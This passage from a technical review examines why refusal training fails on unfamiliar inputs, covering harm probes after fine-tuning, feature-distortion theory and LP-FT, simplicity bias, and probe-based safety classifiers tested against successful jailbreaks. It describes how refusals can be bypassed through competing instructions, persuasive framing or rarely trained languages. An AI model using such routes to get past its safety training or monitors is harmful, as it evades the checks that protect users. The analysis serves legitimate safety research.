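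Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, fitted probes on Llama-2-chat-7B to recognise harmful requests paired with safe replies. The same probes were more than 10% less accurate at every layer on versions of the model fine-tuned with LoRA. They conclude that LoRA had changed the features that normally trigger a safe reply. The drop shows that something changed, but not that the information was lost, because accuracy can also fall just because the probes' old threshold no longer suits the scores.

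A probe can still work after fine-tuning has substantially rotated the direction it relies on. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compares four base models with their chat and distilled successors. The distilled models were fine-tuned on the written reasoning of a stronger reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC of probes carried over unchanged from the base models shifted by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest.

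Some simple geometry explains most of this. Suppose the two classes form equally wide, round, bell-shaped clouds. If the direction between them turns by an angle $\theta$, an otherwise ideal old probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of their separation. Its AUROC is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\cos\theta \cdot \Phi^{-1}(A)\right),$$

where $A$ is the AUROC of a newly fitted probe and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the distilled Llama model, the angle was 35° and a new probe scored 0.930. The formula predicts about 0.89 for the old probe, which actually scored 0.897. In all four distilled models, the old probes kept more of the separation than the formula predicts. Part of the turn was probably at right angles to the probe's own direction, where the probe can't detect it.

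Directions based on unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts during distillation, so the turn wasn't specific to safety. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed the activations in a preliminary test, so the kind of training also matters. The study measured only detection and did not test whether the successors refused harmful requests.

Tian and colleagues trained three models on 300 general harmful examples, after which the models largely stopped refusing. They fitted separate probes before and after this training. In the later layers, the probes fitted after training had AUROCs above 0.97, even though the models complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in one test. The harm information was therefore still linearly readable. But the probes only had to separate ordinary harmful and harmless requests about cybersecurity, which may also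 differ in wording.

The harm direction had turned by 54° on average across five models, and by 72° in Llama-3.2-3B. At 72°, the formula predicts that an old probe would score only about 0.72 even if a new one scored 0.97. A researcher who tested only the old probe could easily conclude that the model had lost most of its ability to detect harm.

A large turn may also affect the model itself. If later layers still respond to the old direction, they receive a weaker harm signal, even though a new probe reads the information well. This would fit Li and colleagues' explanation, but fine-tuning can also change the later layers, so an intervention is needed to show whether the turn causes the loss of refusals.

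### Competing goals and gaps in safety training

The underdetermined loss is one explanation for failures to refuse. Jain, Lubana and colleagues describe two others, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. The first is competing objectives, where models learn both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety datasets are much smaller and less varied than pretraining data, and mostly in English, so a model may understand a language or format in which it has rarely been trained to refuse.

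The second explanation overlaps with the toy model, where refusal fails on combinations of harm and wording that the training data left out. Competing objectives can cause failures even when refusal depends entirely on harm. Suppose the toy model has the harm-only setting, and an instruction to be helpful subtracts 5 from its refusal score. The score falls from 3 to −2, which lowers the probability of refusal from 95% to 12%. The harm signal is unchanged, as it is when a wording-only model answers a mildly worded harmful request, so a harm probe can't distinguish the two cases.

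Strengthening the harm signal can distinguish a model with competing goals from one that refuses based on wording alone. If the signal doubles, the model with competing goals refuses 98% of the time, while the wording-only model still refuses 5%. In Kompella and Mahajan's similar test on Sarvam-30B, adding a harm direction made the model refuse most of the harmful Indian-language requests that it had previously answered. So the harm signal could already cause refusal on those requests, but its effect was too weak or something opposed it. This rules out refusal based on wording alone in these cases, but refusal could still depend on both harm and wording.

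Other observations would help separate the explanations. If goals compete, removing the competing instruction while leaving the harmful request unchanged should restore refusals. Some parts of the network should also work against refusal. Sarvam-30B's last attention layer may be one, since halving its output restored many refusals. If coverage is the problem, the model should fail to refuse plain harmful requests in languages or formats that are rare in the safety data, even without a competing instruction. Training on a few refusals in one of those languages should then fix many failures in that language but do little for persuasive requests in English.

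Qwen3-30B-A3B complies with harmful requests more often in Indian languages than in English. A gap in safety data seems to explain this better than competing goals do. Compliance with persuasively framed requests is harder to attribute to one cause, because a persuasive justification gives the model a reason to help and may also be rare in safety data.

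## Feature distortion and why fine-tuning can fail outside its training data

Gaps in safety training are one case of a general problem. Fine-tuned models often do well on inputs from the same source as their training data (in-distribution) and worse on inputs from a different source (out-of-distribution). *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proved that fine-tuning can fail on out-of-distribution inputs even if the pretrained model already has exactly the right features for them, so poor performance doesn't necessarily mean that the model never learned what those inputs require.

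Feature distortion can cause fine-tuning to fail outside its training data. Fine-tuning changes a model's features for inputs like the training data but leaves them as they were for very different inputs. The model uses the same output layer for both, but training fits that layer only to the changed features.

Kumar and colleagues compare fine-tuning with linear probing. They train the probe as the model's new output layer and keep the rest of the network frozen, rather than using the probe to diagnose a finished model. If linear probing does better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs, the pretrained features contained information that the fine-tuned model failed to use. This resembles the knowing-doing gap, although their theory is about a simple mathematical model, and they originally tested it on images, not language.

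### The two-layer linear model

The model in the theory is

$$f(x) = v^\top B x,$$

where $x$ is an input of $d$ numbers. The matrix $B$ turns the input into $k$ features, and the vector $v$, called the head, weights the features to give one output. For a sense of scale, Kumar and colleagues suggest 10,000 input numbers and 100 features. The model has no non-linear step, so it computes the same thing as a single weight vector $w = B^\top v$. It still trains differently from a one-layer model, because the update to each layer depends on the current values of the other.

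The correct output for every input, familiar or not, is $v_\star^\top B_\star x$. Pretraining supplies a starting matrix $B_0$, and the pretrained features are good if $B_0$ is close to $B_\star$. The rows of each matrix have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The distance between the two matrices is the smallest value of $\lVert B_0 - U B_\star \rVert$ over all rotations $U$. Rotations don't count as errors because a matching rotation of the head cancels them.

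The training inputs span a subspace $S$, the set of all their weighted sums. The theory assumes that the dimension of $S$, $m$, is less than $d-k$, so there are many directions in which no training input has any component. Kumar and colleagues write $S^\perp$ for the set of inputs at right angles to all the training data. Many different weight vectors $w$ fit the training data perfectly but disagree on $S^\perp$, so the model's answers there depend on where training starts and how it proceeds.

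### Which features change

Fine-tuning minimises the squared error on the training data by gradient descent on both $v$ and $B$. Let $r_i = v^\top B x_i - y_i$ be the model's error on training example $i$. A small change $dB$ alters that example's output by $v^\top (dB)\, x_i$, so the gradient of $r_i^2$ with respect to $B$ is $2 r_i\, v x_i^\top$. Adding up the examples gives

$$\nabla_B L = 2\sum_i r_i\, v x_i^\top.$$

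The features of any other input $u$ are $Bu$. To find how a training step changes them, multiply the gradient by $u$:

$$(\nabla_B L)\,u = 2v\sum_i r_i\,(x_i^\top u).$$

If $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, each $x_i^\top u$ is zero, so the sum is zero and the features of $u$ keep their pretrained values throughout fine-tuning. If $u$ lies partly in $S$, only its component in $S$ can change its features.

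The output for $u$ can still change, because it is $v^\top B u$ and training also updates $v$. Errors arise because training adjusts $v$ to suit the new features of the training inputs, and the model then applies the updated $v$ to the old features of everything else.

### How the head and the features change together

The distortion would be harmless if the head could reach its ideal value $v_\star$ while the features stayed put. A conservation law usually prevents this. Kumar and colleagues study gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, where the two layers change at the rates

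$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -2\sum_i r_i\, B x_i, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = -2\sum_i r_i\, v x_i^\top.$$

By the product rule, $vv^\top$ and $BB^\top$ then change at the same rate, which is

$$-2\sum_i r_i\left(B x_i v^\top + v x_i^\top B^\top\right).$$

Their difference therefore never changes:

$$vv^\top - BB^\top = v_0v_0^\top - B_0B_0^\top.$$

Kumar and colleagues credit this balance law to earlier work, including *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018). With only one feature, $v^2$ minus the squared length of $B$ stays constant during training. If the head grows, the feature weights must grow too, and they can grow only along directions that the training data contain.

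### A worked example

The smallest example has two input numbers and one feature. The true weights are (0.6, 0.8), and the pretrained feature has the same weights. All the training inputs lie on the first axis, and the target for the input (1, 0) is 0.6.

Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and solves $0.6v = 0.6$, so $v = 1$. The model's weights are then (0.6, 0.8), which give the correct output for every input.

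Fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and changes both layers. No training input has a second coordinate, so the second feature weight stays at 0.8. The balance law keeps $v^2 - B_1^2$ at its starting value of $0 - 0.36 = -0.36$, where $B_1$ is the first feature weight. Training stops when the model fits the data, so $vB_1 = 0.6$. Combining the two equations gives

$$B_1^4 - 0.36\,B_1^2 - 0.36 = 0,$$

and therefore $B_1 = 0.898$ and $v = 0.668$.

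| | Linear probing | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Head $v$ | 1 | 0.668 |
| Feature for the trained input (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.898 |
| Output for (1, 0); correct value 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Feature for the untrained input (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Output for (0, 1); correct value 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.534 |

Fine-tuning fits the training data with a larger feature and a smaller head. On the untrained input, the feature hasn't grown to make up for the smaller head, so the output is too low.

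Suppose that the feature measures harm and that the model refuses when its output is above 0.55. The fine-tuned model's output is 0.6 for the trained request, which it refuses, and 0.534 for the untrained one, which it answers. The harm feature for the untrained request is still 0.8 after training, so a probe would detect the harm. Real refusal involves many features and non-linear layers, so this example shows only that such a failure is possible.

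Stopping the training early would not help. The head grows steadily from 0 to 0.668, so the output for (0, 1) is even lower throughout earlier training. Starting with a larger head can make this output too high instead. If $v$ starts at 2, fine-tuning ends with an output of about 1.55 for (0, 1), almost twice the correct value.

### The general lower bound

Kumar and colleagues' main theorem extends the example to any number of features. Let $L_{\text{ood}}$ be the average squared error on out-of-distribution inputs. At every time $t$ during fine-tuning,

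$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}(t)} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ | Average squared size of the new inputs along the direction where they are smallest | 1 (assumed) |
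| $\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)$ | Cosine of the largest principal angle between $R_0$, the input directions that the pretrained features read, and $S^\perp$ | 0.8 |
| $k$ | Number of features | 1 |
| $\varphi^2 = \lvert (v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\rvert$ | Initial head error, or how badly the starting head matches the ideal one | 1 |
| $\lVert w_\star\rVert$ | Length of the true weight vector | 1 |
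| $\epsilon$ | Feature error, or the distance of the pretrained features from the ideal ones | 0 |

Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to subspaces. If the cosine is zero, some combination of features has no component in $S^\perp$, and the theorem does not apply. Kumar and colleagues show that this happens with probability zero when the training subspace is chosen at random.

In the example, the bound is $0.8 \times 1/4 = 0.2$, and the actual error after fine-tuning is about 0.27. The proof drops constant factors, so the formula is better for showing what the error depends on than for calculating it.

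The proof is short when the pretrained features are perfect. Suppose that at some moment the fine-tuned model were right on every input. On $S^\perp$ the features still have their pretrained values, so the outputs there can be right only if the head equals $v_\star$. The model's overall weights must also be right, so $B^\top v_\star$ equals $B_0^\top v_\star$. Multiplying the balance law by $v_\star$ on both sides gives

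$$(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - \lVert B_0^\top v_\star\rVert^2 = (v^\top v_\star)^2 - \lVert B^\top v_\star\rVert^2.$$

The two squared lengths are equal and cancel, which leaves $(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 = (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2$, so the initial head error would have to be zero. A head that starts at random or at zero almost never meets this condition, so the fine-tuned model must be wrong somewhere. The full proof uses the same argument but also accounts for small errors.

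The bound can be much lower than the true error. The initial head error depends only on squares, so it is zero for a head that starts at $-v_\star$. In the example, the model fine-tuned from $v = -1$ outputs −0.8 for (0, 1) when the correct value is 0.8, yet the bound is zero. The bound also falls as the pretrained features get worse, because their errors could cancel the errors from fine-tuning. Finally, the bound guarantees an error in at least one direction outside the training data, but not in all of them. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that there is an error in every such direction, but they have not proved it.

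### Comparison with linear probing

Linear probing has no such minimum error. Kumar and colleagues show that its out-of-distribution error is at most a constant times the feature error, as long as the training data contain something of every direction that the features read. As the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of the two methods' errors therefore goes to zero in probability:

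$$\frac{L_{\text{ood}}(\text{linear probing})}{L_{\text{ood}}(\text{fine-tuning at any time } t)} \longrightarrow 0 \quad \text{as } B_0 \to B_\star.$$

For normally distributed training data, the paper also derives how accurate the pretrained features must be for probing to have a high probability of outperforming fine-tuning outside that distribution. The requirement gets stricter as the number of features grows.

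Fine-tuning does better in distribution. A new head has only $k$ adjustable numbers, while the training data vary along more than $k$ directions. If the pretrained features are slightly wrong, generally no head on top of them can fit all the data, but fine-tuning can correct the features and fit the data exactly. The worked example doesn't show this because its training data vary along only one direction, so a single head weight can fit them.

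### Linear probing, then fine-tuning

According to the theorem, the problem comes from the poor starting head, which suggests fitting the head first. LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning) does this with the features frozen, then trains the whole network from there. Other researchers had already used LP-FT as a practical trick, but not to improve performance on unfamiliar data.

Kumar and colleagues prove that LP-FT works if the pretrained features are perfect. Probing then finds the ideal head, so the model makes no errors on the training data and every $r_i$ is zero. Both gradients are therefore zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the model stays right everywhere. In the worked example, this means $v$ stays at 1.

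This is a weak guarantee, because it covers only a case in which probing alone would have been enough. LP-FT is useful in practice when the features need some correction, and Kumar and colleagues could not prove an upper limit on its error in that case. The argument for using it then is that a nearly correct head makes smaller errors, which change the features less. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) supports this with experiments on image and molecule data, in which the length of the probing stage affected how much the features changed afterwards, from a strong change to a tiny one.

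### Tests on images

Kumar and colleagues tested these predictions on ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning on six image datasets. In Living-17, for example, the model learns to recognise bears from pictures of black bears and sloth bears, and is then tested on brown bears and polar bears. In DomainNet, it learns from sketches and is tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. The pretrained networks included CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with captions, and networks trained on unlabelled images with a method called MoCo.

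| Accuracy | Fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution, average of 6 datasets | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Out of distribution, average of 10 shifts | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| DomainNet, out of distribution | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| Living-17, out of distribution | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |

The averages match the theory: fine-tuning did better than probing in distribution and worse out of distribution. But three of the ten shifts account for most of the out-of-distribution difference. Probing led by 24 percentage points on DomainNet and by about 18 on each of two difficult variants of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Its median lead across all ten shifts was about 4.5 points.

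LP-FT also did better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar data when the two were equally accurate on the original task. Kumar and colleagues compared versions of a fine-tuned model and an LP-FT model that both scored 97.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On similar photographs from another dataset, STL, the LP-FT model scored 90.2% and the fine-tuned model 81.8%. However, LP-FT did not always beat probing. When they repeated the Living-17 test with two CLIP networks, LP-FT closed 86% and 75% of the accuracy gap between fine-tuning and probing on the unfamiliar animals.

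Kumar and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models did worse simply because they had trained for too long. They chose the learning rate and stopping point that gave the best accuracy on the out-of-distribution test data, which a developer could not normally do. Fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing with settings chosen the same way. The theory predicts this, because its bound holds throughout training. The exception was a set of satellite images, where fine-tuning overtook probing, 40.2% to 37.1%.

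### How far the features moved

The theory also predicts that features change more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. On Living-17, Kumar and colleagues measured the distance between each image's features before and after fine-tuning. The average was 0.0188 in distribution and 0.0167 out of distribution. After LP-FT, the averages were 0.0011 and 0.0009, almost twenty times smaller. Four of the five datasets measured showed the predicted order after fine-tuning, while the satellite images showed the reverse.

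These results support the theory's general prediction more than its details. In the linear model, the features of inputs at right angles to the training data do not move. On Living-17, the features of unfamiliar images moved 89% as far as those of familiar ones. Pictures of polar bears have much in common with pictures of black bears, so the test was far from the extreme case in the proof. An 11% difference in movement may not be enough to explain the loss of accuracy. The smaller movement under LP-FT may also come partly from lower learning rates, since Kumar and colleagues mention that LP-FT tended to work best with lower rates than fine-tuning did.

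More recently, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger changes. CLIP's activations before and after ordinary fine-tuning had a similarity of only 0.40 on CKA, a score that is 1 if two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few interpretable features, detected only 19% of the original features after fine-tuning.

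The second figure probably overstates how much information fine-tuning destroyed. Morelli and colleagues fitted the autoencoder only to the original model, so, like a fixed harm probe, it could miss features that had only moved to new directions. Rotations don't change the CKA score, so it is better evidence of a real change. A direct test of feature distortion would compare familiar images with unfamiliar ones, and neither figure comes from such a comparison.

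### When fine-tuning does better

Fine-tuning should do better than probing if the pretrained features are poor, because it can improve them. Kumar and colleagues tested this with an older MoCo network whose accuracy on ImageNet was 10% worse. On the unfamiliar animals in Living-17, fine-tuning scored 71% and probing scored 66%.

This can happen in a variant of the worked example where the true weights are still (0.6, 0.8) but the pretrained feature has weights (0.28, 0.96), which put too little weight on the first coordinate. Probing needs a head of 2.14 to fit the training data, so it outputs 2.06 for (0, 1) instead of 0.8. Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ gives 0.72. The feature is too large on the second axis and the fine-tuned head is too small, so the two errors mostly cancel. Such cancellation is why Kumar and colleagues have to subtract the feature error in their bound.

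Fine-tuning should also outperform probing when the new data are very similar to the training data. On CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected in nearly the same way as CIFAR-10, fine-tuning scored 92.3%, compared with 82.7% for probing and 93.5% for LP-FT.

The result for CIFAR-10 and STL is less certain. Kumar and colleagues found that probing beat fine-tuning on STL, 85.1% to 82.4%. Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023), in *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, used the same kind of network and pretraining, but found that fine-tuning beat probing by about 8 percentage points on STL and 4 on CIFAR-10.1. Training details can therefore change which method does better. Trivedi and colleagues confirmed that probing has a large advantage on DomainNet and a smaller one on Living-17.

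They suggest that the best method depends on how much the features need to change. After LP-FT, CKA similarity to the pretrained network was 0.99 on Living-17 and 0.92 on DomainNet, but 0.79 on CIFAR-10, where fine-tuning did well. Similarity may have been high on Living-17 because it is a subset of ImageNet, and the network was pretrained on ImageNet images.

### Tasks that need a new feature

LP-FT has a further weakness if the new task requires a feature that the pretrained network lacks. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies this case in a network with one non-linear layer. The network learned all but one of the features it needs during pretraining.

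In the probing stage, the head can't use the missing feature, so it compensates by giving the existing features the wrong weights. Once full fine-tuning begins and the network starts to learn the missing feature, those weights have to change again, and the existing features change with them. LP-FT therefore "only delays feature distortion", as Boursier and Flammarion put it. In their simulations with 20 pretrained features, LP-FT eventually distorted those features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did.

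The network can provably learn the new feature and keep the old ones if the head trains much faster than the features. The proof covers the limit of an infinitely faster head and assumes that the features are at right angles and that the number of input dimensions is large compared with the square of the number of features. Under these conditions, the number of training examples needed grows with the number of input dimensions but not with the number of pretrained features. In the simulations, training the head faster and penalizing features for moving away from their pretrained values both caused almost no distortion, although training took longer.

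Kumar and colleagues had tried similar methods on Living-17. Training the head with a ten times higher learning rate gave 80.4% accuracy on the unfamiliar animals, and penalizing feature changes gave 80.0%. Both did better than ordinary fine-tuning (77.7%) but worse than LP-FT (82.6%). The two sets of results are compatible if Living-17 needs few new features, which is likely given what the network saw in pretraining.

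Evidence from other settings is also mixed. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) reports that LP-FT was better than other methods at adapting a shared model to each participant's data while keeping its general knowledge. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that LP-FT was generally ineffective for large vision models with little training data.

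The starting weights of the pretrained network may matter too. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) finds that smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let a simplified network both reuse and refine its pretrained features. Kumar and colleagues' theory leaves out this influence because it covers only the head's starting point.

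### Simplicity bias

Even if fine-tuning preserved every feature, a model could still learn to rely on the wrong ones. Neural networks tend to use simple features, such as textures and backgrounds, instead of more complex ones that would generalise better. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a good fine-tuning method must limit this tendency, called simplicity bias, as well as feature distortion.

They tested it with domino-like images, each with a CIFAR-10 photograph in one half and a handwritten digit in the other. The photograph determines the correct label. In training, each class of photograph nearly always appeared with its own digit, so the digit was an easy shortcut. They then tested the models on STL photographs with random digits, where the shortcut no longer worked.

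| Accuracy with random digits | Digit matched in 95% of training images | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 79.1% | 78.6% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 60.2% | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| LP-FT | 84.2% | 78.1% | 75.5% |

Fine-tuned models relied heavily on the digit. Their accuracy was at least 97.9% when the digits in the test images matched the photographs as in training. When the digits were random, linear probing did much better than fine-tuning, even if the digit had matched in every training image. The pretrained features therefore contained enough information to recognise the photographs, but the fine-tuned models mostly didn't use it. LP-FT did best when the digit matched in 95% of training images, but linear probing was slightly ahead at 99% and 100%. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that some change to the features helps as long as the shortcut is not too reliable.

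In a safety dataset, alarming wording could be a shortcut like the digit. The earlier toy model of refusal fails for this reason, because training puts more weight on strong wording signals than on harm. The worked example of feature distortion has no shortcut. The model relies on the correct feature, but the head gives it too little weight on unfamiliar inputs. More varied training data would help in both cases, by breaking the link between wording and harm in the first and by covering more directions of the input in the second. A better starting head addresses only the second problem directly, and it can make the first worse if the head has learned the shortcut.

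The domino results can't show whether fine-tuning erased the information about the photographs or the network merely stopped using it. As with harm signals, a new probe fitted to the fine-tuned network could help distinguish the two, if the digits in the probe's training data were random.

Trivedi and colleagues also tried to make the probing stage of LP-FT less dependent on simple features. One method trains the head to keep its prediction nearly the same when the features shift slightly in the most disruptive direction. Another averages several heads that each use only some of the features. On the domino images, the modified versions of LP-FT improved accuracy with random digits by at least 2%. On CIFAR-10, the first method raised average out-of-distribution accuracy from 86.8% to 89.0%, while CKA similarity to the pretrained network stayed at about 0.78. The gain therefore did not come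 from reducing distortion, which supports the view that simplicity bias is a separate problem. On Living-17 and DomainNet, however, the modified methods helped little or not at all.

No method was best on every safety measure either. LP-FT had the best average rank, but ordinary fine-tuning ranked higher at resisting deliberately altered images and giving realistic confidence levels on unfamiliar data. On DomainNet, ordinary fine-tuning classified 42% of the altered images correctly, compared with 19% for LP-FT, even though it was much less accurate than LP-FT on normal images.

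## Probing and fine-tuning compared in language models

The theory of feature distortion describes a network that gets a new output layer and learns to predict a number. A chat model instead keeps its output layer from pretraining and learns to write text during safety fine-tuning. LoRA also limits the weight changes to low-rank corrections.

The most important difference is that fine-tuning a chat model adds no new output layer, or head. In Kumar and colleagues' proof, the error outside the training data comes from a poor starting head, but a chat model's existing head already turns activations into sensible words. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) raises the same problem about earlier language experiments. Studies that fine-tune a model without adding a random head are not directly comparable with Kumar and colleagues' results.

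The closest thing to a head in a chat model is probably the late computation that turns recognition of harm into refusal. Before safety training, a model may represent harm well but rarely refuse because of it, so this computation works poorly at first. Safety training then adjusts it together with the earlier layers that supply the harm signal. This is only an analogy, since the computation spans many non-linear layers and several tokens, and no theorem covers it. The computation also doesn't start from random weights, since base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun.

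If the analogy holds, an unfamiliar harmful request keeps its original harm features, but the late layers no longer match those features because they have adapted to the altered ones in the training prompts. A probe fitted before safety training should therefore still detect harm in unfamiliar requests that the trained model answers. If the harm signal had disappeared from those requests, feature distortion would be the wrong explanation.

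A fine-tuned model called DarkIdol fits part of this prediction. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a method that examines activations to find models with altered safety training. The method can't detect the change in DarkIdol, whose safety behaviour differs although the geometry of its mid-network activations is intact. But any change confined to the late layers would produce this result, with or without distortion.

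The training method may also affect how much a model's features change. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning quickly adds highly specialised features, while reinforcement learning largely preserves the base model's representations. If the same is true of safety training, teaching refusals through demonstrations is more likely to distort features than teaching them through reinforcement learning.

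### The neural tangent kernel

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the explanation of LP-FT to transformers. They used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one example changes a model's output for another. For a model with a single output $f$ and weights $\theta$, it is

$$K(x, x_i) = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

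The kernel is positive if a small weight change that raises the output for $x_i$ also raises it for $x$. If the two gradients are at right angles, training on $x_i$ doesn't affect the output for $x$. The method treats the output as a linear function of the weights, which is accurate only while the weights stay close to their starting values. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that regularised fine-tuning keeps them close enough.

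Tomihari and Sato applied the kernel to a classifier $f(x) = V\phi(x) + b$, where $\phi$ gives the features and $V$ is the head. After one training step with learning rate $\eta$, the outputs and features change by

$$\Delta f(x) = \eta \sum_i \left[P(x,x_i) + F(x,x_i)\right]\delta_i, \qquad \Delta\phi(x) = \eta \sum_i \Theta^{\phi}(x,x_i)\, V_0^\top \delta_i.$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the difference between the correct label and the predicted probabilities, $V_0$ is the starting head, and $\Theta^{\phi}$ is the kernel of the features. The term $P$ comes from changes to the head and $F$ from changes to the features.

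In the linear model, $\Theta^{\phi}(x,x_i)$ depends only on the inner product of the two inputs, so an input orthogonal to all the training data keeps its features, as in the original theory. In a transformer, an input's features change little if their gradients overlap little with those for the training examples. An input that looks ordinary to a reader may therefore still have little gradient overlap with the training data, which is the kind of unfamiliarity that matters for distortion.

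Fitting the head first reduces feature changes partly because it makes $\delta_i$ smaller and partly because it makes the head much larger. The feature change is proportional to $V_0$, but its effect on the output is proportional to the square of $V_0$, because $F$ contains the head twice. In a model with one feature and a head weight of 1, raising the output by 1 with the head fixed requires moving the feature by 1. With a head weight of 25, it requires moving the feature by only 0.04.

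At a fixed learning rate, a larger head moves the feature further in each step. It reduces total movement only if training needs fewer steps or uses a lower learning rate, as LP-FT usually does.

The head grows during probing because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the scores for right and wrong labels move apart. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, probing increased the head's length from about 0.8 to about 30, while ordinary fine-tuning barely changed it. The features then moved 3.3 during the fine-tuning stage of LP-FT, compared with 21.2 in ordinary fine-tuning. Tomihari and Sato also rescaled the head before fine-tuning, and larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes.

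A large head can make a model overconfident. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the average difference between confidence and accuracy was 18.9 percentage points after LP-FT and 13.6 after ordinary fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, which divides all the output scores by one constant, cut these differences to 2.4 and 1.8 without changing which answer scored highest.

Tomihari and Sato proved that, for one training step in the linear model, the head's part of the kernel is the same under LoRA as in full fine-tuning, and the features' part is approximately the same apart from a constant factor. LoRA should therefore behave much like full fine-tuning in which the features learn at a different speed. Developers usually give LoRA a higher learning rate, which can offset the factor if it is small. On RTE, the rate was 100 times higher than in full fine-tuning, and the features moved 71% as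 far. Fine-tuning with LoRA may therefore still distort the features.

### LP-FT on unfamiliar text

Tomihari and Sato ran these tests on RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019 that isn't designed to write text. On eight standard language tasks, LP-FT beat ordinary fine-tuning on five, lost on two and tied on one. They also trained the model to classify the sentiment of Amazon reviews, then tested it on text from three other sources.

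| Accuracy | Amazon (in training) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 88.7% | 44.3% | 52.2% | 72.5% |
| LP-FT | 88.9% | 45.4% | 52.0% | 73.8% |
| LoRA | 86.1% | 46.7% | 55.3% | 72.9% |
| Linear probing, then LoRA | 88.2% | 43.4% | 48.8% | 72.3% |

These results give little support for Tomihari and Sato's conclusion that LP-FT is more robust than fine-tuning on unfamiliar text. LP-FT gained 1.1 points on DynaSent and 1.3 on SST-5 but lost 0.2 on SemEval, and the standard deviations across five runs were about as large as the gains or larger. Probing before LoRA lowered accuracy on all three unfamiliar sets.

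Linear probing did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all four sets, but in Kumar and colleagues' image tests it usually did better on unfamiliar data. This is consistent with the theory if RoBERTa's features needed too much correction.

The feature measurements also fit the theory poorly. Ordinary fine-tuning moved the features of unfamiliar text 87% to 95% as far as those of Amazon reviews. LoRA moved them only 58% to 75% as far, so its changes were much more uneven. If uneven change were the main cause of errors, LoRA should have done worse on unfamiliar text, but it had the highest accuracy on two of the three sets. LoRA also moved all the features less, which may have helped.

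Later theory still doesn't apply directly to chat models. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) derives guarantees for a pretrained network with a new, randomly initialized head, which a chat model doesn't have. Anguita and colleagues tested their theory about starting weights on transformers, but the task was modular arithmetic.

### Probes and fine-tuned safety classifiers

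Research on safety monitors compares probes with fine-tuned models on tasks much closer to refusal. But these studies measure how well each method classifies prompts, which doesn't show whether it would make a chat model behave better. A monitor can block a harmful reply without changing the chat model's tendency to write it.

The closest comparison to Kumar and colleagues' experiments comes from Anthropic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers to detect requests for help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts included prompts disguised in ways absent from the training data and 2,500 successful attacks by outside testers.

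The researchers compared several kinds of classifiers: probes on a large chat model, copies of that model with only the last layers fine-tuned, and smaller models from the same family with every layer fine-tuned. They compared detection rates at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

| Method | Added computation, as a share of the large model's | Detection on the test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than a full classifier costing 0.6% |
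| Probe on each token, using the highest moving average | 0.1% | Between full classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on the end of an added question about harm | 3% | Similar to the moving-average probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a full classifier costing 25% |

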